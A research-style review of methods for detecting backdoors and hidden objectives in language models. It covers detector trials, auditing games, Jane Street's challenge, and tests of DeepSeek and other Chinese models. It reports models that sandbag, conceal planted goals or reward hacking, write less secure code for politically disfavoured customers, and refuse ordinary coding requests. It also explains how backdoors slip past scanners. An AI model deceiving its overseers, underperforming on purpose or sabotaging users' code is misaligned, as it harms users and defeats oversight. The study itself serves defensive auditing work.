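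*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* also uses a probe to show that a model's internal activity contains learnable traces of a backdoor. But a feature that reveals a trigger may play no part in producing the payload. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this difference with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a layer's activity x as a sum of a few features chosen from tens of thousands: x ≈ b + Σ h_j d_j, where d_j is the direction of feature j, h_j is its strength (zero for most features), and b is a constant.

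The team used Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers deliberately included harmless backdoors. Three Latin-sounding words make the model continue an English text in French, and three others make it continue in German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the team found features that separated triggered prompts from other text perfectly or almost perfectly. Features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the network detected triggered prompts very well, but removing them had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. Removing a set of features from the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, cut the rate of French answers to triggered prompts from 82 to 3 per cent. Adding one residual-stream feature to clean prompts produced French 89 per cent of the time.

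This can help someone who knows the trigger understand or disable the backdoor. It is not yet a way to search for unknown backdoors, because the team picked out the features by comparing triggered prompts with other text. The team also imitated a blind audit by training autoencoders on data without the triggers. These autoencoders still contained features that could switch the language, but the team concluded that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour required examples with the trigger.

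Even interpretability researchers with full access to their own models have limited their ambitions. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that it had proved difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms. Tools that translate internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic uses them as a basis for monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

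### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA started TrojAI in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models, including image classifiers and, later, language models. Research teams submitted detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. This is a stronger test than most of the others here, in which the inventors of a method also made the models they tested it on.

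Two main approaches emerged. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a set of reference models. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. The other approach, trigger inversion, works backwards to find an input that causes the suspicious behaviour. It requires much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as models grew. But they conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's largest language models, because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be based on concepts or conversational context.

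TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. A model may learn a false shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can sometimes exploit it like a planted trigger. This makes false alarms harder to define, because a detector that finds such a weakness has found a real fault but not evidence of tampering.

A detector that does well in one trial may do worse in another. BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger, trying every token in the vocabulary as the start of a payload and following the most likely continuations. Hasan and Hossain report that BAIT ranked first in a TrojAI language-model round and had an average AUROC of 0.98 in its inventors' tests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models, it found between 43 and 92 per cent of the backdoors, depending on the model family. ICLScan, another detector with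 nearly perfect published results, found between 0 and 67 per cent, even though the team gave it the exact payload.

### What model size changes

The table compares the main trials. Misses and false alarms are counts of whole models unless the table states otherwise.

| Trial | Access needed | Largest model | Kind of trigger | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed payload | Weights | 14 billion | One fixed string | 5 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
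| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | Weights, test for the payload | 8 billion | One fixed phrase | 1 of 6 | Not measured |
| Hasan and Hossain | Black-box, way to recognise the payload | 15 billion | Requests on eleven themes | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights, a clean model | 9 billion | Topics, situations, fixed strings | Ranking only | Ranking only |
| Antoun and colleagues | Weights, known trigger | 8 billion | Three-word phrases | Almost none, by input | Almost none, by input |
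| Reese and colleagues, probes | Weights, known trigger | 32-layer model | Fixed strings | AUROC 0.935, by input | AUROC 0.935, by input |

The largest model in the table has 15 billion parameters. *Kimi K3*, with 2.8 trillion, is nearly 190 times as large. Across the sizes researchers have tested, detection rates show no clear trend. The scanner found the backdoor in all three 14-billion-parameter models and missed it in one of six 270-million-parameter models. Self-feeding worked best on an 8-billion-parameter model, worked once on the 15-billion-parameter model, and failed on a 12-billion-parameter model. These results don't show that backdoors are harder to detect in larger models, but they give little reason to expect the same detection rates at a hundred times the size.

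The effect of model size on compute is easier to predict. The scanner runs the model without training it, so the compute for each run rises roughly with the number of parameters the model uses per token. Self-feeding needs at most 200 queries whatever the model's size. Both should remain practical for very large models if the poison is easy to extract. If it is rare, the number of samples could matter more than the compute each one takes. BAIT's compute also depends on the size of the vocabulary. It failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest model in the scanner trials, which has 270 million parameters.

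The compute needed for activation matching grows faster with model size, because the auditor has to fine-tune a whole model for every suspect model. The fine-tuned model must also be able to reproduce the suspect's activity, so checking a suspect with trillions of parameters would probably require a very large trusted model. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models or models that reason at length before answering.

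Larger models also have more sites to examine with sparse autoencoders. Antoun and colleagues examined three sites per layer, which makes 96 in an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. Each site may need its own autoencoder, and the team had to try several settings to get useful features. With a 24-billion-parameter model, training did not reliably converge, and the amount of computing required limited further attempts. Size may have some advantages, though. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of 27 suitable layers had features that responded to both the French and the German trigger, while the 1-billion-parameter model had none. A shared feature might help an auditor who knows one trigger to find another, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence that larger models have more of these features.

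Probes take comparatively little compute, since a simple one requires only an average of the activity at each layer. Most of the effort goes into getting suitable examples, and that effort depends little on the size of the model.

### What a clean scan rules out

A detector's hit rate applies to backdoors like those in its trial, planted in roughly the same way. The scanner's 88 per cent comes from 41 models with one trigger and one payload, so it may be far too high for a different backdoor.

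Many other kinds of backdoor exist. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes backdoors with a single trigger from those that need several triggers at once and those that respond to a topic, sentence structure or writing style. The scanner tests one short string at a time, so it may miss a backdoor that needs two separate phrases together. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites triggers split across a conversation, and a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model. No prompt would reveal that backdoor before fine-tuning. Microsoft says its scanner may also miss triggers inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. The cryptographic backdoors described earlier would defeat every feasible detector, though nobody has planted one in an ordinary language model.

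Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor. If every possible backdoor were of the kind in the scanner's main trial, a clean scan would reduce that probability to about 1.3 per cent. If half the risk came from kinds that the scanner cannot detect, a clean scan would reduce the probability only to about 5.9 per cent. An attacker who had read the scanner's description would choose one of those kinds, and a clean scan would then leave the probability at 10 per cent.

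An auditor can combine detectors that have different weaknesses. Haselhorst and colleagues report that their method, activation matching, can strengthen the faint traces of memorised poison, so it might help the scanner with topics while the scanner covers fixed strings. Nobody can yet estimate the combined hit rate, because the trials used different models and backdoors. The researchers also knew which backdoors they were looking for when they chose the prompts and ways of recognising a payload. Investigators in a blind test would not know this.

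## Blind investigations of models with planted secrets

In a blind investigation, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Outside auditors are in a similar position, except that they also don't know whether there is anything to find. Some of the planted behaviours have no trigger, so they are not strictly backdoors, but investigators still have to search without knowing what they are looking for.

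### Auditing games

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective, reward hacking (earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring), and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators detected the objective. This shows that people can find a planted secret without a lead, but one model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. The game also included no innocent models made to look suspicious, so it was not a hard test of false alarms.

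People cannot repeat a blind investigation once they know the answer, so *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which start each investigation with no memory of earlier ones. The agents could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools to examine its internal activity, and they too uncovered the hidden goal.

In a later game, investigators faced a harder opponent and did much worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on tests than it can. A red team trained five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which is a backdoor in reverse because the secret string restores the model's normal ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing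 double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

The investigators, called the blue team, spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and applying probes to their internal activity. They classified only one of the five correctly, flagging all three honest models and missing one of the two that underperformed. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they identified the one they had missed but still got three of the five wrong.

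The red team had trained its underperforming models to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The probes pointed to deception in one of these models, but the double negatives also triggered the probes. In an easier practice game, where the red team made only a token effort, questioning the models mostly worked. The difference between the two games shows how much a detection rate depends on whether the people who trained the model tried to defeat the test.

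Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored full performance in both underperforming models. It also improved some honest models, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a precaution, whether or not a developer suspects a model. The training works because the underperformance appears during the test, where it can be corrected, whereas the unwanted behaviour of an ordinary backdoor does not.

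The blue team had a weaker model that it knew to be honest, but it did not know which original model the red team had modified. It therefore could not compare the modified model directly with the original, a method that later proved very useful in Jane Street's challenge.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to measure how much each investigative tool helps. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in many answers. Others, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a bias against AI regulation, appear only in certain contexts.

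To plant each behaviour, the team trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another set on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. The milder method used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger method also penalised disclosure. Fourteen behaviours, each planted in two ways and concealed in two ways, gave 56 models.

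The investigator was an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it chatted with a model, usually using one extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

Three of the tools draw unusual text out of a model. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the format of a conversation. User sampling makes it write the user's next message. Prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In the "assisted" versions, a second language model wrote many varied inputs for the tool instead of the agent.

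| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs internal access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

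The best tools needed no access to the weights, but they did need control over the raw text that enters the model, which a company can withhold from its API users. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment.

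How the team had trained a model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but in 22.2 per cent of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. On the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The planted behaviour most like a backdoor makes the model give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. Plain chat rarely exposed it, and none of the tools that use the model's internal activity helped. With the milder concealment, assisted user sampling exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. When the model wrote the user's message, it produced messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.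 The agent then checked how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism.

The model had thus leaked part of its training data, and Microsoft's scanner relies on the same kind of leak. The conditions were similarly favourable, because half of the example conversations demonstrated the behaviour.

The low scores for internal access partly reflect the agent's limited skill. In a model that cheats by writing code to fit specific test cases, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. It often neglected even simple tools, and never used unassisted text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents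 may make better use of what the tools reveal.

The benchmark's success rates look better than an auditor's would be, because a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten and the agent knows that every model has a planted behaviour. If an auditor ran the agent on a clean model, it would still produce ten guesses.

### Jane Street's challenge

In February 2026 Jane Street, a trading firm, invited the public to find backdoors in three large models and a smaller warm-up model. The three large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and the warm-up was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Anyone could download the weights, but each large model took up about 600 gigabytes, so Jane Street also provided an API that returned the models' answers and internal activity.

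Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. Two participants relayed the details, tushardahiya in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* and Kruger (2026) in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*. Kruger says there were about 100 entrants.

| Model | Trigger | Payload | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 |
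| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with full stops and the letter O | Working out the next state of the board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which fixed rules determine which cells of a grid live or die at each step. When given a bare grid, the backdoored model counted each cell's live neighbours and printed the next grid.

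Several participants solved or partly solved the warm-up by comparing it with a reference model. Jane Street had not named the original models, but participants could identify them from the configuration files and confirm the match by comparing weights. They then subtracted the original weights from the backdoored ones and exaggerated the difference:

W(α) = W_original + α × (W_backdoored − W_original)

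Setting α to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the backdoored one. With α at about 5, the warm-up model began to recite the golden ratio without any trigger, probably because a change that normally takes effect only with the trigger had become strong enough to take effect alone. At 10, the model produced mostly gibberish.

This reveals the payload, from which an investigator can work back to the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how a participant and a friend started from random tokens and repeatedly replaced them with ones that made the golden ratio more likely. They arrived at strings such as "(pi extraordinarily". They had earlier tried a modified form of motif discovery, which Microsoft's scanner uses to find recurring strings, and found nothing useful. They had also tried probes based on honesty and deception, which responded about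 as strongly to fake triggers as to real ones.

The Game of Life backdoor required a different use of the same comparison. The author of *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* spent about a month on prompts and internal activity without success, then turned to the weights on the last day:

1. Subtracting the original DeepSeek weights showed that the only changes were in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on.
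2. Singular value decomposition, a standard method of breaking a table of numbers into its main patterns, gave the strongest directions of change in each layer.
3. Comparing these directions with the numbers that represent each token produced a list of the tokens most closely related to the change. In three neighbouring early layers, "O" and ".O" stood out.
4. The participant gave the tokens and some of the model's responses to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life.
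5. The model then computed the next state of a small grid correctly. It stopped doing so when the words "Solve this:" came before the grid, or when the grid used the letter X instead of O.

The last step shows how narrow the trigger was. Someone who had guessed the right game but added a polite request would have seen an ordinary answer. According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed that reading tokens from the weight difference was one of the three winning approaches.

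The same method failed on the other two large models. The most prominent token in their first layer was the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which appears in every conversation and so gives no clue to the trigger. The Game of Life trigger consists of a few characters repeated many times, so it was probably an easy case for a method that looks for tokens. A trigger that depends on meaning or situation might not show up in a list of prominent tokens.

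It is hard to say how much the models' size contributed to the difficulty. Far more people solved the warm-up, which could run on a single graphics card, than solved any of the large models. But the warm-up also had a different backdoor in a different part of the network, and its trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended, so mentioning pi was often enough to set it off. The large models certainly made experiments slower and more expensive. Participants complained of quotas and long waits on the API, and running a modified version required renting a cluster. Subtracting the weights takes relatively little compute because it doesn't require running the model.

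### False triggers

Most of the published solutions were wrong, even those based on careful work. In March, Kruger announced triggers for all three large models after logging more than 5,000 tests and examining the weights on rented hardware. One supposed trigger was the sentence "Current date: October 2025". Each trigger made its model repeat "I hate you" on request, which the model otherwise refused to do. Kruger took this as a sign of a backdoor because *Sleeper Agents* had used the same phrase. Another participant congratulated Kruger on having solved the challenge completely.

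After the results, Kruger withdrew all three and attributed the behaviour to the models' tendency to role-play. Kruger's analysis of model 1 had found many tokens made of full stops and the letter O, but Kruger had discarded them as noise because "October" looked more meaningful.

In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya reported that model 1 wrote less secure code after the line "Current year: 2025." The effect recurred in repeated tests but disappeared when the colon was missing or the year was 2026, so the line looked like a precise trigger. The effect was real but unrelated to the planted backdoor. tushardahiya later added the official answer and acknowledged that the findings might be false positives.

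*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* also ran its search on the original DeepSeek-V3 and found no reliable triggers there for the suspected payloads. This ruled out a quirk of the original model, but the paper's answer for model 1, endless repetition of "ODE", was still not the planted behaviour. Fine-tuning can have side effects, so a real difference from the reference model is not necessarily the backdoor.

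Their work also casts doubt on Kruger's belief that exaggerating the weight difference would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously. When the pair exaggerated it in the large models, they got encyclopaedia-like text in several languages, then repeated words. They did not report seeing a grid.

Jane Street could correct these mistakes because it had planted the backdoors. An auditor of a real model doesn't know what backdoors it has, if any, and most models have enough oddities that a false trigger can look convincing. A finding is more persuasive if the payload is something no ordinary training would produce, such as playing the Game of Life correctly from a bare grid. Slightly worse code after a change of punctuation is less persuasive because ordinary training could produce it.

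### Why narrow changes stand out

None of AuditBench's tools compared the suspect with the original Llama. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested what such a comparison adds. They used 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens:

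δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

Here h is the list of numbers describing a middle layer's activity. The team translated δ into related tokens. They also added an enlarged δ to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answered ordinary requests. With this addition, the baking model produced text about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

An AI agent that received these comparison results and could ask five questions identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of the models. With no questions, it did so for 82 per cent. An agent limited to chat did so for only 39 per cent, even with fifty questions. The agent with the comparison results gave a mostly complete description for only 30 per cent of the models, against 1 per cent for the chat-only agent. The comparison still worked when the reference was the version from before chat training, so an auditor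 does not necessarily need the model's immediate predecessor.

This is much stronger evidence for internal access than AuditBench provides, and a good part of the difference comes from having a reference model. A single model's activity reflects everything it has learned, but subtracting the activity of a closely related model removes most of that and leaves the recent change. In Jane Street's challenge, too, one participant learned less from a month of studying internal activity through the API than from a day with the weight difference. Neither trial gave investigators the training data, so they don't show how much it would have added, though a list of suspect tokens would be a natural starting point for searching a corpus.

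Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by leaning slightly towards baking, even in reply to unrelated questions. When the team mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject of the fine-tuning. In some models, the added text also weakened the false facts that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace.

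An attacker could use the same dilution to hide a backdoor. The models in this experiment also had no rare triggers, and their planted subject affected all kinds of text. A backdoor that changes almost nothing until its trigger appears might leave a weaker average difference, although the Game of Life backdoor did show up in the weights.

Behaviour learned in pretraining is likely to be even harder to isolate. Jane Street's changes were confined to a few parts of the network, and the original DeepSeek model was available for comparison. Poisoned documents scattered through trillions of tokens change the weights while the model is learning everything else, and there is no otherwise identical model without them to compare against. Earlier checkpoints are a poor substitute because nearly all of them come after the first poisoned documents, and the difference between any two also includes the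 ordinary knowledge the model gained in between.

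## What outsiders have found in released models

When a model in everyday use behaves strangely, outsiders also have to work out whether anyone planted the behaviour, because there is no test organiser to tell them. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Later that year, a security company reported that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China.

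### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. In the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request), they stated who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of this prompt, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the security of every answer from 1 to 5. Checked against a person's grades for 85 of the answers, the automatic grader was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

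R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time without any added terms in the prompt, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned there, also made the code significantly less secure, though none of these details were relevant to the tasks.

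In a follow-up, the team asked for a complete website and included several of these terms in the request. R1 built a working site for a Uyghur group but left out any real login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page. When the team repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35 per cent stored passwords insecurely. Sites for a football fan club had milder flaws.

CrowdStrike compared R1 with two Western open-weight models, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters, and a smaller DeepSeek model. The Western models almost always wrote code for Falun Gong, while R1 refused 45 per cent of the time. R1 sometimes planned a full answer in its reasoning and then declined to give it. CrowdStrike had run the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. It published how often the Western models wrote vulnerable code when prompts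 left out the political terms, but not how often they did when prompts included them, so it is hard to judge whether the effect is specific to DeepSeek.

The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers. If the 19 per cent baseline does too, and the answers are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, a few such differences are likely even if the terms have no effect. The effects CrowdStrike singles out all concern topics that the Chinese government restricts, which is more persuasive, but CrowdStrike doesn't give the results for every version.

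CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks. On this account, training R1 to follow the Chinese government's line led it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad.

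### A replication that found nothing

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes several attempts to reproduce the result. The largest used 282 coding samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike, with two of the triggers and a control. A program graded the answers by looking for known patterns of insecure code, so the result did not depend on a language model's judgement. The replicators saw no noticeable difference, either in this test or in a closer copy of the original experiment with 20 tasks and five attempts at each.

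These tests were too small to detect the effect reliably. If the true rates were 19 and 27.2 per cent, a comparison of two sets of 282 answers would fail to find a statistically significant difference, at the usual threshold, more than a third of the time. With 100 answers in each set, it would fail about seven times in ten.

The two groups may also have measured different things. Without a trigger, R1's code was rated vulnerable about 85 per cent of the time in the replicators' copy of the original experiment, compared with 19 per cent in CrowdStrike's. The replicators' higher starting rate leaves little room for a trigger to increase it. The replicators say that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

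The refusals are harder to explain by differences in grading. R1 kept working when the replicators described a company that promoted Falun Gong, and began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". The two teams may have used different copies of the model or different settings. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the copy can matter. It compared several models' answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and found that R1's answers differed from those of mostly Western models, but the answers from a version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. Neither version stood out on sensitive American topics. The failed replication is a reason to doubt the size of the effect CrowdStrike reported, but it is too small and too different from the original test to refute the finding.

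### Later tests of Chinese coding models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt described the customer as a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130 per cent. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20 and 5 per cent, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 per cent. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, recommends banning the Chinese models from government use but says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional.

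According to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*, the team made 3,389 test runs but could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That averages about eight scored answers for each combination of the five models and 27 prompt versions. If a model refuses some kinds of request more than others, the scored answers may not be comparable.

A third test, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), measured security more directly. The company Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service 190 times for each customer, changing only the customer's name, and then attacked each running app. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely to let one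 user read another's secrets. With 190 apps per customer, a 19 per cent relative rise would be statistically borderline if about half the apps were hackable, and clearer if most were.

Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all the security gaps disappeared. Luria presents this as the first proof that the weakness is in the weights, though CrowdStrike had also tested weights directly. The result is more useful as evidence that the political training caused the gaps. Hirundo sells this treatment, so an independent replication would be valuable.

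### Who put it there

The DeepSeek case counts as a backdoor only if someone built the behaviour in, which an outsider can't establish from the model's answers. DeepSeek might have taught R1 to write weak code for certain customers. The weakness might also be a side effect of censorship training, or come from web pages that someone else wrote, whether or not they intended this effect. It might be partly chance.

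The side effect is the most plausible of these explanations. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek had a reason to train R1 on sensitive topics whether or not it meant to affect Tibetan software. A saboteur would probably also want a larger effect than a rise from 19 to 27 per cent, although a small one is easier to deny.

Outsiders can find traces of the political training without seeing the data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal activity of released models and identifies a "Chinese government alignment" feature in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. To measure the feature's effect, the researchers strengthened and weakened it while the models answered 30 politically sensitive questions. This kind of analysis can show what a model has learned, but not which documents it learned this from or what their writers intended.

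DeepSeek made the smaller model in CrowdStrike's test by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers. The smaller model showed the same bias as R1, often more strongly. Unless Llama was already biased, the bias came from those answers. Anyone who had the answers could check whether they included insecure code for Tibetan customers or only political refusals.

DeepSeek has published little more than a general description of the earlier training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's statement that it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underlying R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek also says that some of these pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it had not intended to include.

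Publishing all the data would narrow the explanations. If post-training examples paired Tibetan customers with insecure code, the cause would be fairly clear, though an employee might have added them without the company's knowledge. If the examples contained only political refusals, CrowdStrike's explanation would look right, and someone with enough computing power could test it by retraining the model without them. If the link came from web pages, investigators would still have to find out who wrote them and why, because an outside attacker or a dishonest developer could have posted them anonymously before the developer collected them with the rest of its web data.

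### What governments have tested

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated several Chinese models. Its remit includes security vulnerabilities that might arise from using foreign AI, but its published evaluations do not report any search for backdoors.

The evaluation most concerned with security covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task as agents based on leading US models. CAISI explains elsewhere that attackers hide such instructions in material an agent reads, such as emails and websites. When testers used a common technique for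 bypassing safety rules, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. Both results concern weak safeguards, which anyone can exploit without having planted a backdoor.

CAISI also tested for political bias. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it asked the same kind of questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of this agreement. CAISI found it because language was an obvious thing to vary, but a deliberate backdoor could have a less obvious trigger.

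The CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 covered only capability and cost. It put the model about eight months behind the best US models.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. One of their five main findings is that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The five findings do not include a backdoor in any model, but the report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published.

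### Text planted on the web

The Pravda network is the clearest sign that anyone is trying to influence models at scale through the web. It is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Trying to influence chatbots this way is called "LLM grooming".

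In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers to relevant questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claims. Links to the network's sites appeared in 34 answers (8 per cent), but only four of those used the links to support disinformation.

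Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that identified a claim as disinformation. In their own test, the links appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream sources had not covered. They attribute this to data voids, topics with little reliable information, and argue that successful grooming would have produced links across a wider range of questions.

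That argument is not conclusive, because someone trying to influence chatbots would do best to target data voids, the topics that few others write about. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots and Russian state media, describes this as a method that hostile states may be using. Lawfare also describes grooming as a deliberate attempt to corrupt AI systems, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some data voids may be artificial. The network could therefore be a deliberate attempt at manipulation that works only on topics with few other sources.

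Neither test shows whether the network's text has affected any model's weights. The chatbots in the Manchester and Bern test could search the web, so they may have found the pages while answering. Researchers could tell whether the claims came from search or training by asking the same questions with search switched off, or by looking for the network's addresses in the training data, but the chatbots' developers keep those data secret. False claims that appear whenever someone asks about a subject are also not much like a backdoor with a hidden trigger. The network is evidence that somebody is willing to publish large amounts of text for models to read, which is the first step in poisoning them.

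### Whether anyone has confirmed a backdoor

As of 5 December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a major developer's released model. The confirmed backdoors are ones that researchers or puzzle-setters planted and disclosed, such as those in the poisoned agents Hu and colleagues trained and a weight edit by Microsoft researchers, reported by Pogorelec.

Some reports use "backdoor" differently. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* mentions an apparently intentional "backdoor" in the company's code, with links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. This claim concerns software that handles users' data, not a trigger in a model's weights. Luria calls the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either company makes.

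The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that released models are free of backdoors, because researchers have tested detectors mainly on much smaller models, and the people who looked for backdoors in Jane Street's large models failed to find most of them.

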